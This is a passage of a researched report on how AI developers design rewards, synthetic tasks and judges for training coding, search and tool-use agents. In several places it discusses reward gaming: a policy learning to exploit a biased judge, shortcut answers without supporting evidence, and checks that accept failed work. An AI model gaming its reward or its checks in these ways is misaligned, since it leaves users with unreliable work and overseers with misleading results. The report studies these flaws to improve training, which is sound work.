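| Model | What the developer counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Sandboxes running at once | Over 10,000 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Environments running at once | 20,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Coding-agent tasks | 24,667 |
| GLM-5 | Software environments | Over 10,000 |
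| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Tasks made by inserting bugs | About 800,000 |

Moonshot's 10,000 sandboxes handle programming contest problems as well as software engineering, so readers can't infer from that figure how many GitHub issues K2 trained on. For contest problems, Moonshot retrieved human-written unit tests from its pretraining data to make the reward more accurate. Zhipu's 10,000 environments come from thousands of projects in nine programming languages, and its system runs just over 1,000 attempts at a time.

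Building environments seems to be the bottleneck. An earlier stage of GLM-5's training used about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests as plain text, which requires no libraries or working tests.

Alibaba's post on Qwen3-Coder, as quoted by Willison, says the key challenge of reinforcement learning for agents is scaling environments, and presents the 20,000 parallel environments as the answer. Weights & Biases' *Qwen unviels a 480B parameter coding model*, a second-hand summary from a machine-learning software company, adds that automatic pipelines created coding problems with test cases, on the idea that code is hard to write but easy to check by running it. This account fits the post.

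*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives far more detail on the tasks themselves. Besides using real pull requests, the Qwen team uses language models and fixed rules to put bugs into projects that already have working environments. It keeps a bug only if existing tests fail because of it and pass again once it is undone. A language model then writes the issue, and the team withholds the test files that trigger the bug so that the agent can't work backwards from them.

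This method avoids the bottleneck because one environment can hold many bugs, but 800,000 tasks made this way are much less varied than 800,000 projects would be. Inserted bugs may also differ from the ones people make. A real bug can come from a misunderstanding that affects several files, and undoing a single change wouldn't fix it.

Some of these tests filter training data instead of serving as rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the team had the larger Qwen3-Coder attempt the synthetic tasks, then trained Qwen3-Coder-Next to imitate the successful attempts. The team also trained separate experts, including one for software engineering, and distilled them into the released model, much as DeepSeek did for V4.

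*SWE-Universe* reports the clearest before-and-after result. Reinforcement learning with the pass or fail reward raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages. That gain of about 10 points is large, even though it uses the highest score reached during training. The researchers also applied the method to Alibaba's flagship Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, but without a score from before the training, we can't tell how much the method contributed.

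### Terminal tasks

Some tasks people give coding agents, such as setting up a server or finding out why a disk is full, have no associated issue or pull request. For GLM-5, Zhipu therefore built thousands of terminal environments, in which the agent types commands and a test script checks the result.

Zhipu made some of its tasks from a collection of real ones. A language model proposed variations, and an agent turned each proposal into a description, a Docker environment and a test script. Another agent then revised each task against human-written criteria, checking that the environment could be built, that the tests matched the description, and that there were no easy shortcuts. More than 90% of the Docker environments built correctly.

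For the rest, Zhipu gave a coding agent a web page about a technical subject and asked it to write a task based on the page. The agent ran a validation script on its own work and kept revising until the task passed.

These generated tasks have had less human checking than GitHub issues, where a person found the problem, maintainers accepted a solution, and people usually wrote the tests. A language model generating a task may get the subject wrong and repeat the error in the test. Automatic validation would probably miss this because the task and the test would be consistent. The 90% figure doesn't rule it out either, since an environment can build correctly even if its test is bad.

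### When the sandbox crashes

Sometimes an attempt fails because the sandbox environment broke down, and scoring it 0 would penalize the agent for something it didn't do. For GLM-5, Zhipu records why each attempt failed and excludes those that ended because the environment collapsed.

When Zhipu leaves attempts out, the group that the algorithm compares becomes smaller. If more than half of the original group is still valid, Zhipu repeats some of the valid attempts to replace the missing ones. Otherwise, it drops the whole group.

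Suppose eight agents attempt a task, three sandboxes crash, and one of the other five agents succeeds. If the crashes counted as failures, the mean reward would be 0.125 and each crashed attempt would have an advantage of −0.125, even if the agent had been one command away from a correct fix. Zhipu's rule removes the three crashed attempts and brings the group back to eight with three copies of valid attempts. With four crashes, only half of the attempts would be valid, and the rule would discard the whole group. Which attempts are copied has a small effect, because a successful attempt that appears twice counts twice.

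But agents can cause crashes themselves, for example by starting a process that uses up all the sandbox's memory. If the log records such a crash as an environment failure, the agent never learns to avoid causing it. Zhipu doesn't explain how it distinguishes these crashes from accidental ones. Excluding crashes is still the better choice if most are accidental, as Zhipu implies.

Zhipu also discards attempts that began under too old a version of the model. Hard tasks probably take the longest, so this rule may remove some of the most useful attempts. Moonshot pauses unfinished attempts and resumes them in the next round of training, so a single attempt includes work from different versions of the model.

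### Does the training improve other skills?

*GLM-4.5* claims that training on search and software engineering carried over to other skills, such as the ones tested by Terminal-Bench. Supporting this would require the same model's scores before and after that training, but the paper gives only the finished model's Terminal-Bench score, 37.5%, alongside those of other models such as Claude Sonnet 4 (35.5%) and Kimi K2 (25.0%). These models differ in almost every respect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one training stage. The paper includes training curves for several of its choices in mathematics and science, but none for this claim.

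DeepSeek has evidence against part of the claim. Its experimental model V3.2-Exp had reinforcement learning for agents only in search and code environments. DeepSeek compared it with a fine-tuned version of V3.2 on three benchmarks of general tool use and concluded that training on code and search alone brought no improvement. The two models may differ in other ways, so this test is also imperfect, but it is more evidence than the GLM-4.5 team offers for the opposite conclusion.

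The claim about Terminal-Bench is easier to believe, because an agent that fixes bugs already gets much practice running commands. But the Qwen team found that models trained on examples recorded in one agent framework did much worse in another, even when the job was the same. Examples from OpenHands, a framework specialized for software engineering, transferred poorly to one called SWE-agent, while transfer in the other direction was moderately successful. These models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the finding bears on the GLM-4.5 claim only indirectly.

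Zhipu later built thousands of terminal environments for GLM-5, which suggests that it didn't want to rely on transfer from GitHub issues to terminal tasks.

### What a passing test doesn't measure

If the calendar fix opens a security hole or makes the app slow, all 235 tests may still pass. The tests also don't check whether the next programmer will understand the code. An agent that rewrites 300 lines to fix the calendar earns the same reward as one that changes two lines.

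The GLM-4.5, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 reports don't describe any reward for readable code or small changes in software tasks. For Kimi K2, Moonshot sets a token limit for each type of task, and cuts off and penalizes responses that exceed it. DeepSeek applies a length penalty to agent tasks. But these rules measure how much the agent writes during an attempt rather than how much code it changes. They could work against good engineering, because an agent that investigates carefully before editing will usually use more tokens than one that guesses.

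Qwen checks for some of the missing qualities when it selects examples for fine-tuning. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, an agent plays the user and tries to run the code in each response, and a judge ranks answers for accuracy, usefulness and style. For web pages, a model that can read images checks screenshots for layout and completeness, and an automated browser tests the interactive parts. These web page checks can catch faults that unit tests miss, such as a button that nobody can see. None of Qwen's checks directly measures whether the code is easy to maintain.

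Human evaluation doesn't necessarily penalize correct but untidy code. Zhipu had experts work through 52 programming tasks with GLM-4.5 and three rival models. The experts judged the models mainly on whether they completed the task, and broke ties by how reliably each model called its tools and how many tokens it used.

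## How do search agents earn their reward?

A GitHub issue comes with a fix and tests, so developers can grade a coding task without first having to work out the answer. For questions people type into a search engine, someone would have to research each answer, and the hardest questions, which are the most useful for training, would take the longest. Developers therefore pick a fact first, then write a question that has that fact as its answer and takes many steps to solve.

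*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a search model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, gives the reasons for using synthetic questions. Research-level questions are scarce on the web, and paying people to write them is slow and expensive, whereas a language model can write them in large numbers. Checking a synthetic question is also much easier than solving one, because the answer was known before the question was written.

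### From an answer to a question

Suppose a developer wants the answer to be Ilse Marten, an invented composer. The developer has a knowledge graph, which is a database of people, places and things with labelled links between them. Four of its links are:

1. Marten composed the opera The Salt Road.
2. The Halvor Theatre opened with The Salt Road.
3. Piet Aldous designed the Halvor Theatre.
4. Aldous also designed Corran railway station, which burned down in 1911.

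The developer removes the names and asks, "Who composed the opera that opened a theatre whose architect also designed a railway station that burned down in 1911?" Getting from Marten to the station took four lookups, but an agent working back from the station may have to read about dozens of station fires before it finds the right architect. The reports call this a multi-hop question because each link is one hop.

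Zhipu made some of the questions for GLM-4.5 automatically from knowledge graphs. For others, people helped extract facts from several web pages and obscure some of the details, according to *GLM-4.5*. For instance, changing "in 1911" to "a few years before the First World War" would stop an agent from searching for the year.

*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a research agent from the Chinese developer StepFun, gives the most detailed recipe for writing questions. StepFun starts from an entity in a knowledge graph with 3 to 10 links and follows links outwards until it has 10 to 40 entities. It doesn't expand beyond entities with very many links, such as more than 1,000, because the question would drift off its subject. A large country, for example, has links to almost everything. Knowledge graphs lose detail and go out of date, so StepFun searches for evidence of every link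 before a language model writes the question.

Zhipu built its own graph for GLM-5. According to *GLM-5*, the company collected the pages that an early search agent had visited, kept more than two million informative ones, and used a language model to extract entities and relations from them. The questions start from entities that appear fairly rarely. The graph probably favours parts of the web that search agents already reach, though Zhipu keeps adding new pages.

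For V3.2, DeepSeek also starts from obscure entities but doesn't describe a graph. A question-writing agent explores each entity using search tools with configurable depth and breadth, then turns what it finds into a question and answer.

### Removing easy and faulty questions

If Aldous designed a second theatre, the example question has two right answers, and an agent that gives the other composer will earn no reward even though its answer is correct. A question can also have a wrong reference answer, or be so easy that the policy learns little from it.

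For V3.2, DeepSeek has several agents with different checkpoints and instructions attempt each question. A verification agent, which can also search, then checks all the answers in several passes. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a question stays only if the reference answer is correct and every attempted answer is wrong. This removes easy questions, which at least one agent will probably have solved, and some ambiguous ones, where an attempted answer may be correct even though it differs from the reference.

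The rule relies heavily on the verification agent, because every attempt can disagree with the reference answer either when the question is very hard or when the reference is wrong. Suppose 5% of the original questions have wrong references, and every agent fails on 20% of the rest. Without verification, about a fifth of the surviving questions would have wrong references.

The rule also favours questions that may be too hard to give GRPO the mix of successes and failures it needs within each group. If four agents attempt each question, a question they solve half the time is kept in only 6% of cases, while a question they solve 5% of the time is kept in 81%. DeepSeek must be relying on the policy to sometimes succeed where the answering agents failed, which is plausible as the policy improves.

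Zhipu filters GLM-5's questions in three stages:

1. A reasoning model without any tools makes eight attempts at each question. If it gets even one right, Zhipu drops the question.
2. Zhipu drops the questions that an early search agent can solve in a few steps.
3. A verification agent checks both the reference answer and the answers from the second stage against the question. It rejects questions with more than one valid answer, inconsistent evidence or a wrong reference.

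The first stage matters because an agent that answers from memory earns the same reward as one that searches. Eight attempts have about a 57% chance of exposing a question that the model can answer from memory 10% of the time, so some of these questions will get through. The second stage is less strict than DeepSeek's rule because it keeps questions that the early agent can solve with a long search. These are likely to produce the mix of successes and failures that training needs.

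### One reward for dozens of searches

A single reward for the final answer, as GLM-4.5's search agent gets, can work because a question like the one about Marten is hard to answer correctly by luck. A random guess is right 25% of the time on a four-option multiple-choice question, but far less often when the answer could be any of thousands of composers. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that some of the searches helped, although it doesn't show which ones.

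To score each search separately, the developer would have to know which searches were good. The route through the graph is only one way to find Marten, and an agent might get there faster through a history of opera houses. Rewarding only the answer leaves the agent free to search that way.

In training GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Zhipu applies the reward only to the text the model wrote, not to the tools' output. Otherwise, a successful search would also train the model to reproduce the web pages it read.

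The live web makes the reward noisier, since a page that answers a question today may be gone tomorrow. The Tongyi team cites this instability and the cost of each search as reasons not to train only on the live web. It tests its methods in a simulated environment first, then does the final training in the real one. DeepSeek trains its search agent with real search services. StepFun does too, but to save money it reuses stored results when an agent repeats a query. This should also make the rewards more consistent.

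Scoring an answer also requires deciding whether "I. Marten", or the name in Chinese characters, counts as correct. In its account of agent training for GLM-4.5, Zhipu doesn't say whether it does this by matching text, applying a rule or asking a judge. DeepSeek doesn't give the rule behind its "rule-based" reward for search answers. For GLM-5, Zhipu describes how it made and filtered the questions, but not how it scores the policy's answers.

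Research papers on search agents are more explicit. In *STAMP* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracts the final answer and marks it correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge.

Zhipu found that scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find, depend on both the judge model and its prompt, and that open-source judges can introduce systematic bias. For evaluation, it chose OpenAI's o3-mini because that model agreed best with human annotations. A biased judge distorts scores in evaluation, and in training the policy could learn to exploit the bias.

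### Right answers with bad evidence

Suppose four agents attempt the question about Marten:

- **Full chain:** The agent finds the station, the architect, the theatre and the opera, and cites pages that support all four links.
- **Lucky guess:** The agent remembers that Marten wrote The Salt Road and guesses that it opened some theatre or other. It cites only her biography.
- **Unsupported link:** The agent names everything correctly, but none of its cited pages says that The Salt Road opened the theatre. One says only that the theatre staged it.
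- **Near miss:** The agent traces the chain correctly but names the author of the opera's text instead of its composer.

A reward based only on the final answer gives the first three attempts 1 and the near miss 0. Zhang and colleagues say the problem with such rewards is "shortcut exploitation" and hallucination, and propose adding a reward for evidence. A language model first breaks the question into separate facts, like the four links above. After each attempt, a judge checks whether the agent's response names the people and things in each fact and whether the cited pages support that fact. A program then checks whether each supported fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts. The agent's evidence score is the share of facts that pass all three checks.

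The researchers divide this score by the highest one in the group and combine it with the answer reward:

reward = answer × (0.7 + 0.3 × evidence)

| Attempt | Reward for the answer alone | Facts that count | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Lucky guess | 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.775 |
| Unsupported link | 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.775 |
| Near miss | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The attempt with the unsupported link has good evidence for three of the four facts, but without that link, two of those three don't connect to the answer. It therefore scores no better than the lucky guess, which seems harsh.

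The lucky guess still scores above the group's mean of about 0.64, so training reinforces it, though less strongly than the full chain. The effect is clearer without the near miss. The three remaining answers are all correct, so the answer-only reward would give the policy no training signal. With the combined reward, their mean is 0.85, and training favours the full chain over the other two.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 2,234 synthetic questions. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters, scored 12.2% on BrowseComp before this training. Rewarding answers alone raised its score to 16.0%, and the combined reward raised it to 17.9%. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the starting model scored 20.5%, the answer-only version 18.9%, and the combined version 24.8%. Perhaps the answer-only reward taught the model shortcuts that benefited little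 from having more tokens to search with.

The researchers also tested a method that gives wrong answers partial credit for the hidden entities the agent found, so a near miss would earn some reward. It scored 18.5% on BrowseComp with the larger limit, slightly below the answer-only reward, but did better on two other benchmarks.

*STAMP* has a separate reward for evidence too. Its judge is given the correct intermediate names and checks that the agent found them and that the cited pages support them. Zhang and colleagues don't require the names to match the ones behind the original question, which allows other valid routes.

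How strict the judge should be is a separate problem. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training research agents, includes a prompt that accepts a citation if it supports "some key points" of a claim. The page saying that the Halvor Theatre staged The Salt Road would probably pass. Another of its prompts checks for factual sentences that need a citation but have none.

The large developers' descriptions of answer-based search rewards don't include a check of this kind. Zhipu's third filter for GLM-5 looks at evidence to validate the questions before training, not to grade the policy's attempts. The closest equivalent may be Moonshot's judge for Kimi K2, which looks for unsupported claims. Lv works at Zhipu and Zhang was an intern there, but their paper doesn't show that Zhipu used the method for its GLM models.

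### Questions without a single answer

Some requests, such as comparing heating systems for an old house, call for useful advice that no reference answer can capture. DeepSeek therefore added a second kind of task to V3.2's search training, made up of requests from its existing helpfulness data where search brought a measurable benefit. It doesn't explain how it measured the benefit, but it could have compared answers written with and without search.

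DeepSeek wrote detailed rubrics for these requests, covering several aspects of quality, and a generative reward model scores responses against them. DeepSeek says the added requests better reflect real use, and that the combination lets it train for both factual reliability and practical helpfulness. It doesn't say whether the rubrics cover the quality of sources.

StepFun argues more bluntly against relying on factual questions, writing that "Search is not research." It argues that training and testing on multi-hop questions makes agents behave like web crawlers that collect scattered facts. An agent can find Marten without weighing conflicting sources or organizing an argument. StepFun uses multi-hop questions in its fine-tuning examples, but its reinforcement learning centres on long written reports. The Tongyi model also ends its work with a report, but its team emphasizes questions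 with verifiable answers more.

StepFun also writes the rubric for each research task before the user's request. A language model first writes a hidden summary of the task and a rubric of weighted criteria. Some criteria are explicit requirements, some are implicit requirements that a good report should still meet, and some describe faults. The model then writes the request to fit the rubric. StepFun discards the task if any criterion's role has changed in the process, for example if the request states a requirement that was meant to be implicit. A separate judge checks that the summary, the rubric and the request are consistent.

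These checks don't establish that the facts in a rubric are true. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a stricter procedure that requires supporting evidence for every factual criterion. This evidence may come from a review article. For tasks based on such articles, Meituan can also search for pages other than the original article that support the whole criterion. If it finds only partial support, the criterion must be revised, and if it finds none, the criterion is removed. This makes a rubric less likely to require a fact the agent can't find.

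Grading a single report against a full rubric could take a large model dozens of calls, so StepFun trains a cheaper judge to imitate a stronger model's scores and explanations. At first, this judge could mark a criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied, worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points. But StepFun found that strong models agreed less with each other, and with human experts, about which criteria were partially satisfied. The judge now scores a good quality as 1 only if the report fully achieves it, and a fault as 1 even if it is only partly present.

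StepFun says the final reward depends on each verdict and its weight, which probably means a weighted sum. Suppose a report fully meets a criterion with weight 3, partially meets one with weight 2, and partly commits a fault with weight −2. It would earn 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 if partial verdicts counted for half, but under the strict rule it earns 3 + 0 − 2 = 1.

The reward arrives only when the report is finished, but StepFun doesn't give every step the same credit, as GRPO does. It uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm with a second model, called a critic, that predicts the final reward at each point. With StepFun's settings:

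advantage at a step = final reward − critic's prediction before that step

Suppose a report earns a reward of 0.8. If the critic predicted 0.4 before the agent opened an important set of statistics and 0.7 afterwards, opening them gets an advantage of +0.4 and the next step gets +0.1. StepFun argues that this helps with long research tasks, where a single final score gives little information about any one search. However, the credit is accurate only if the critic predicts well, and StepFun supports the choice with earlier research on reasoning models rather than a direct comparison with GRPO.

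StepFun trains the judge on requests, rubrics and reports, and doesn't mention giving it the cited pages. If the judge doesn't see those pages, a report could cite one that doesn't support its claim and still satisfy the rubric. Human evaluation only partly addresses this problem. When people compared reports without knowing which model wrote them, StepFun asked them to verify only the main conclusions and figures, because checking everything would have taken too much time and money.

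## How is success judged in tool-use tasks built from synthetic tools and users?

Coding agents train against tests that came with a bug fix, and search agents against answers the developer picked in advance. A request to move a booking, plan a holiday or refund an order comes with no such tests or answers. Bai and colleagues point out that cost, complexity, privacy and access also make real systems hard to train on at scale. An airline, for example, would not let an agent practise by cancelling real tickets. The developer therefore has to invent the tools the agent calls, the user who makes the request, and the check for whether the agent succeeded.

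Some benchmarks also use simulated users. In τ-bench, an agent has to follow set policies while adapting to a conversation with a simulated customer, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). A later version, τ²-bench, lets the simulated customer use tools as well.

A synthetic tool can be a language model that makes up a plausible reply to each call, or a real program with a database behind it. *EnvFactory* (2026), on building such tools automatically, describes the language-model kind as quick to set up but prone to hallucination, which makes it harder for reinforcement learning to carry over to real use. For example, a simulated airline booking tool might confirm a seat and deny it three calls later. If the tools are programs, the reward can come from another program that checks the database at the end to see what the agent changed. If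 a language model simulates the tools, there may be no dependable record, and a judge usually has to decide from the transcript.

### GLM-4.5's two rewards for tool calls

Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 to call functions with two separate rewards, and *GLM-4.5* gives both as formulas. The step-wise reward scores one call at a time against a call that Zhipu annotated beforehand:

step-wise reward = 1 if the call is well formed and matches the annotated call exactly, otherwise 0

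The function's name, its parameters and every other field have to match. The end-to-end reward scores a whole trajectory:

end-to-end reward = 1 if every call is well formed and the task is completed, otherwise 0

Predefined rules in the environment decide whether the agent completed the task, or else a judge does.

In an invented example, Dana Ruiz asks a sports centre to move her daughter's beginner swimming lesson from Friday to Saturday. The annotated route has three calls:

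1. `find_booking(name="Dana Ruiz")` returns booking 418.
2. `list_lessons(day="Saturday")` returns lesson 77 for beginners and lesson 78 for advanced swimmers.
3. `move_booking(booking=418, lesson=77)` makes the change.

| What the agent does | Step-wise reward | End-to-end reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the annotated route | 1 for each call | 1 |
| Lists Saturday's lessons before finding the booking | 0 for the first call | 1 |
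| Picks lesson 78 in the last call | 1, 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Writes a malformed first call | 0 for the first call | 0 |

Listing the lessons first is sensible, since neither lookup depends on the other, but the step-wise reward gives it 0. If three other attempts at this step make the annotated call, the mean reward is 0.75 and listing the lessons first has an advantage of −0.75, so training makes it less likely. The agent also gets no signal that its route would have worked, because in step-wise training it writes only a single response to a given history of calls. Zhipu describes these tasks as "static, predetermined decision flows".

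Zhipu still uses the step-wise reward for tasks with a clear procedure. If a bank must confirm a customer's identity before anything else, for example, an agent that skips ahead should score 0. The step-wise reward also penalizes only the call that was wrong. When the agent picks lesson 78, only the last call scores 0, whereas the end-to-end reward penalizes the two good lookups as well. Because each response is short, Zhipu could mix this training into its general reinforcement learning. For the end-to-end tasks, it trained separate expert models and distilled them into the main one.

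Zhipu says it added the end-to-end reward because step-wise training leaves an agent unable to explore, plan or recover by itself. Some of the end-to-end tasks give the agent the whole request at the start. Zhipu generated some of these from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and took others from open-source collections with runnable environments. Other tasks hold back part of the request, and the agent has to get it from a user played by a language model. For example, the user might mention only when asked that she can't come before noon.

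Checking the result instead of the steps can still penalize a valid solution. An agent could cancel booking 418 and make a new one for lesson 77. Dana would be satisfied, but a rule that looks up booking 418 would find it cancelled and give 0. A judge would probably accept the new booking. It might also accept an "all done" from an agent that never made the change, though this is less likely because Zhipu's formula gives the judge the tools' replies along with the calls. Zhipu doesn't say which tasks use rules and which use a judge.

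The simulated user can also make an attempt fail. If it ends the conversation halfway, the agent gets a 0, just as it would for booking the wrong lesson. When Zhipu tested GLM-5 on τ²-bench, it had to adjust the prompt for the retail and telecom tasks because the user sometimes ended the conversation too early. For the airline tasks, it used corrections that Anthropic had proposed. Thousands of automatically generated training tasks probably contain similar faults, since even a well-known benchmark needed these repairs.

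### When one malformed call ends the attempt

For GLM-4.5's search and coding agents, a malformed tool call ends the attempt immediately with a reward of zero. The end-to-end reward for function calling is also zero if any call is malformed, but Zhipu doesn't say whether those attempts end early too.

The rule is harsher on longer tasks. If an agent formats 99% of its calls correctly, a task with 50 calls has about a 40% chance of failing on format alone. At 99.9%, the chance falls to about 5%. Long tasks therefore strongly push the model to format calls correctly, which is useful because software can't execute a call it can't parse. Stopping early also saves the compute that the rest of a failed attempt would use.

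When malformed calls and other failures both receive a reward of zero, the policy learns nothing from a group of four failed attempts, even if one of them failed because of a malformed call. *Agent World Model* (2026), on training agents in synthetic environments, describes a negative reward for malformed calls instead. If that reward were −1 and the other three attempts received zero, the group's mean would be −0.25. The malformed attempt would have an advantage of −0.75, and the other three would each have +0.25. The model would learn to format its calls even on tasks it can't yet solve. The drawback is that it would also become slightly more likely to repeat the other three failed attempts.

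In the same paper, a judge assisted by code gives 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partially completed one and 0 otherwise. An agent gains little by completing only part of a task, but partial completion still scores higher than failure.

Newer work also uses exact matching. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from tasks with known correct calls and makes them harder by adding unhelpful tools, making requests vaguer, and having tools return noisy or wrong results. The correct calls and final answer stay the same, so a program can still check the agent's work against them. A judge handles cases such as whether the agent noticed an error. The method makes difficult tasks easy to grade, but presumably, as in the swimming example, it may mark a correct route wrong because nobody recorded it.

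### Kimi K2's judge selects examples to imitate

Moonshot built a much larger collection of tools for Kimi K2, taking more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and generating over 20,000 synthetic ones. To generate the synthetic tools, it started with broad fields such as financial trading and robot control, identified particular applications within them, and then created the tools each application would need. It then created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools, and wrote tasks for each agent. Every task has a rubric that lists the success criteria, the expected pattern of tool use, and checkpoints.

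Language models also play the users, who have their own personalities and ways of talking. A tool simulator answers the agent's calls and keeps track of their effects, so a file deleted early in a task should stay deleted. The simulator deliberately adds randomness, so calls sometimes fail or only partly succeed. A judge then compares the trajectory with the task's rubric, and Moonshot keeps only those that meet the criteria.

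Bai and colleagues describe this judge as a filter for supervised fine-tuning data, not as a source of reward. They compare the process to large-scale rejection sampling.

This difference limits the damage a bad judge can do. If half of all trajectories fail, and the judge accepts every success and 5% of the failures, just under 5% of the trajectories it keeps will be failures. Training on them will teach K2 a few bad habits. If the same judge supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, that share would grow as the policy learned to exploit the judge.

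It is less clear whether K2 also used simulated tools during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues write in their abstract that the model learned in that stage from "real and synthetic environments", but the tasks they list under verifiable rewards cover maths, science, logic, instruction following, faithfulness, coding and safety. None of these resembles a booking system with a simulated customer. K2's self-critic judges responses to open-ended requests.

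Moonshot acknowledges that simulation has limited fidelity and uses real sandboxes where authenticity matters most, mainly for coding. It calls the resulting demonstrations "verifiably correct", which overstates the check, since a language model verified the simulated ones. Zhipu filtered GLM-4.5's fine-tuning data similarly, using several judges to assess whether each trajectory completed its task.

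*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), on training small models with simulated tools and users, bases its reinforcement learning reward on this kind of rubric. It derives a rubric for each task that covers subgoals, required interactions and forbidden behaviour. The researchers say few others have explored this approach for agents. Listing forbidden behaviour could help catch problems that a check on the result would miss, such as an agent that moves Dana's lesson but reads another customer's bookings on the way.

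### DeepSeek has an agent write the task and its check

For V3.2, DeepSeek wanted tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an agent builds each environment and its tasks from a category such as planning a trip:

1. The agent uses a command line and a search tool to find or generate data, and stores the data in a database.
2. It writes a set of tools for the task, each of them a function that a later agent can call.
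3. It proposes a simple task, along with a solution and a verification function written in Python.
4. It runs the solution and passes the result to the verification function. If the check fails, the agent changes the solution or the check until they agree.
5. It makes the task harder in stages, updates the solution and the check each time, and adds tools if the existing ones no longer suffice.

The solution may only call the tools and do logical computation, so it can't read the database directly. Without this restriction, the agent could write a solution that looks up information no tool provides, and a model in training would face an impossible task.

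DeepSeek illustrates the result with a three-day trip from Hangzhou in October 2025. The traveller doesn't want to repeat any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and every place has to be in the city where they are staying that day. The rules for the second day depend on the price of the hotel:

| Hotel on day two | Restaurants | Attraction ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 800 yuan or more | Under 350 yuan in total, both rated at least 4.0 | Under 120 yuan |
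| 500–800 yuan | At least one rated 4.0 or higher | Under 180 yuan |
| 200–500 yuan | At least one rated 3.2 or higher | No limit |

The agent can call functions that list a city's hotels or look up a restaurant's details, and it submits its plan in a fixed format. In an invented plan, the hotel on day two costs 820 yuan, lunch and dinner together cost 340 yuan, and the ticket costs 100 yuan. The plan fails because a hotel at that price requires two good restaurants, and one of the two is rated only 3.9, while the other is rated 4.3. The agent could find a higher-rated restaurant or switch to a 780-yuan hotel, which requires only one good restaurant.

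A city with 20 hotels, 50 restaurants and 30 attractions would allow about 1.5 million different plans for a single day, but checking a finished plan takes only a few lookups and comparisons. Any plan that meets the conditions can pass, however the agent reached it, which avoids the problem with GLM-4.5's step-wise reward. The function is a verifier because it checks a submitted plan.

DeepSeek publishes the request, the answer format and the tools for this task, but not the verification function, which has to resolve cases the request leaves unclear. For example, the request's hotel price bands overlap at 500 yuan and don't cover 190 yuan. The request also sets no limit on travel, so a plan that crosses China twice in three days could meet every stated condition.

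A more serious weakness is that one agent writes both the solution and the check, as is also the case with Zhipu's generated terminal tasks. If the agent omits the limit of 350 yuan from both, the task will look sound.

DeepSeek's last filter catches only some of these faults. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the tasks and kept those that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. This removes impossible tasks and tasks whose checks reject every answer. But a check that omits a condition makes its task easier to pass, so the filter is more likely to keep it.

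The filter also lets through some tasks that are too hard to give GRPO many groups containing both successes and failures. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of getting through.

These tasks make up only about 5% of V3.2's agent prompts. More than half of the prompts are search questions.

### Did DeepSeek's synthetic tasks help?

DeepSeek tested whether the general tasks were hard enough to be useful, and whether training on them improved performance elsewhere. To measure difficulty, it gave 50 randomly chosen tasks to four models. The columns show how often each model solved a task within one, two or four attempts.

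| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 62% | 75% | 82% |

DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to create the tasks, and the model solved only 12% of its own tasks at the first attempt. This supports the idea that a model can write tasks it usually can't solve if it builds them step by step alongside a solution. With 50 tasks, a ten-point gap between two models could be chance, but the gap between 12% and 62% is too large for that.

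Low scores could also mean that the checks were wrong, but GPT-5 solved 82% of the tasks within four attempts, so at most about a fifth of the sample can have checks that reject every attempt. The experiment does not show whether any checks accept failed attempts.

The V3.2-Exp results also suggest that the tasks varied a lot in difficulty. If every task had a 12% chance of success, four attempts would solve about 40% of them, but they solved 26%. The model must have had a fair chance on some tasks and almost none on others.

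To test for wider benefits, DeepSeek took the fine-tuned version of V3.2 and gave it reinforcement learning on the synthetic general tasks alone. It turned off the model's long reasoning to keep its effect separate from that of the training. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, two benchmarks of tool use through MCP. Reinforcement learning on code and search alone didn't help on these three benchmarks. DeepSeek presents the results as curves and doesn't state the size of the gains in the text.

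This is good evidence that the tasks taught something general. The comparison starts from the same model and changes one thing, and DeepSeek says it didn't use the benchmarks' environments or tools in V3.2's reinforcement learning. The model improved on τ²-bench even though DeepSeek's account of its synthetic tasks doesn't mention a simulated user. Practice at satisfying a long list of conditions apparently helps even when the conditions emerge in conversation. DeepSeek didn't compare the verification functions with a judge on the same tasks, so it's unclear how much they contributed. A less exact reward might have worked nearly as well.

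### Does partial credit help?

Zhipu's formulas give a reward of only 1 or 0, so on long tasks a model may fail for a long time before it receives any reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests alternatives on TravelPlanner, a benchmark much like DeepSeek's trip example. An agent uses six tools to search a local database of flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary. A language model converts the itinerary into a fixed format, and a program checks the result.

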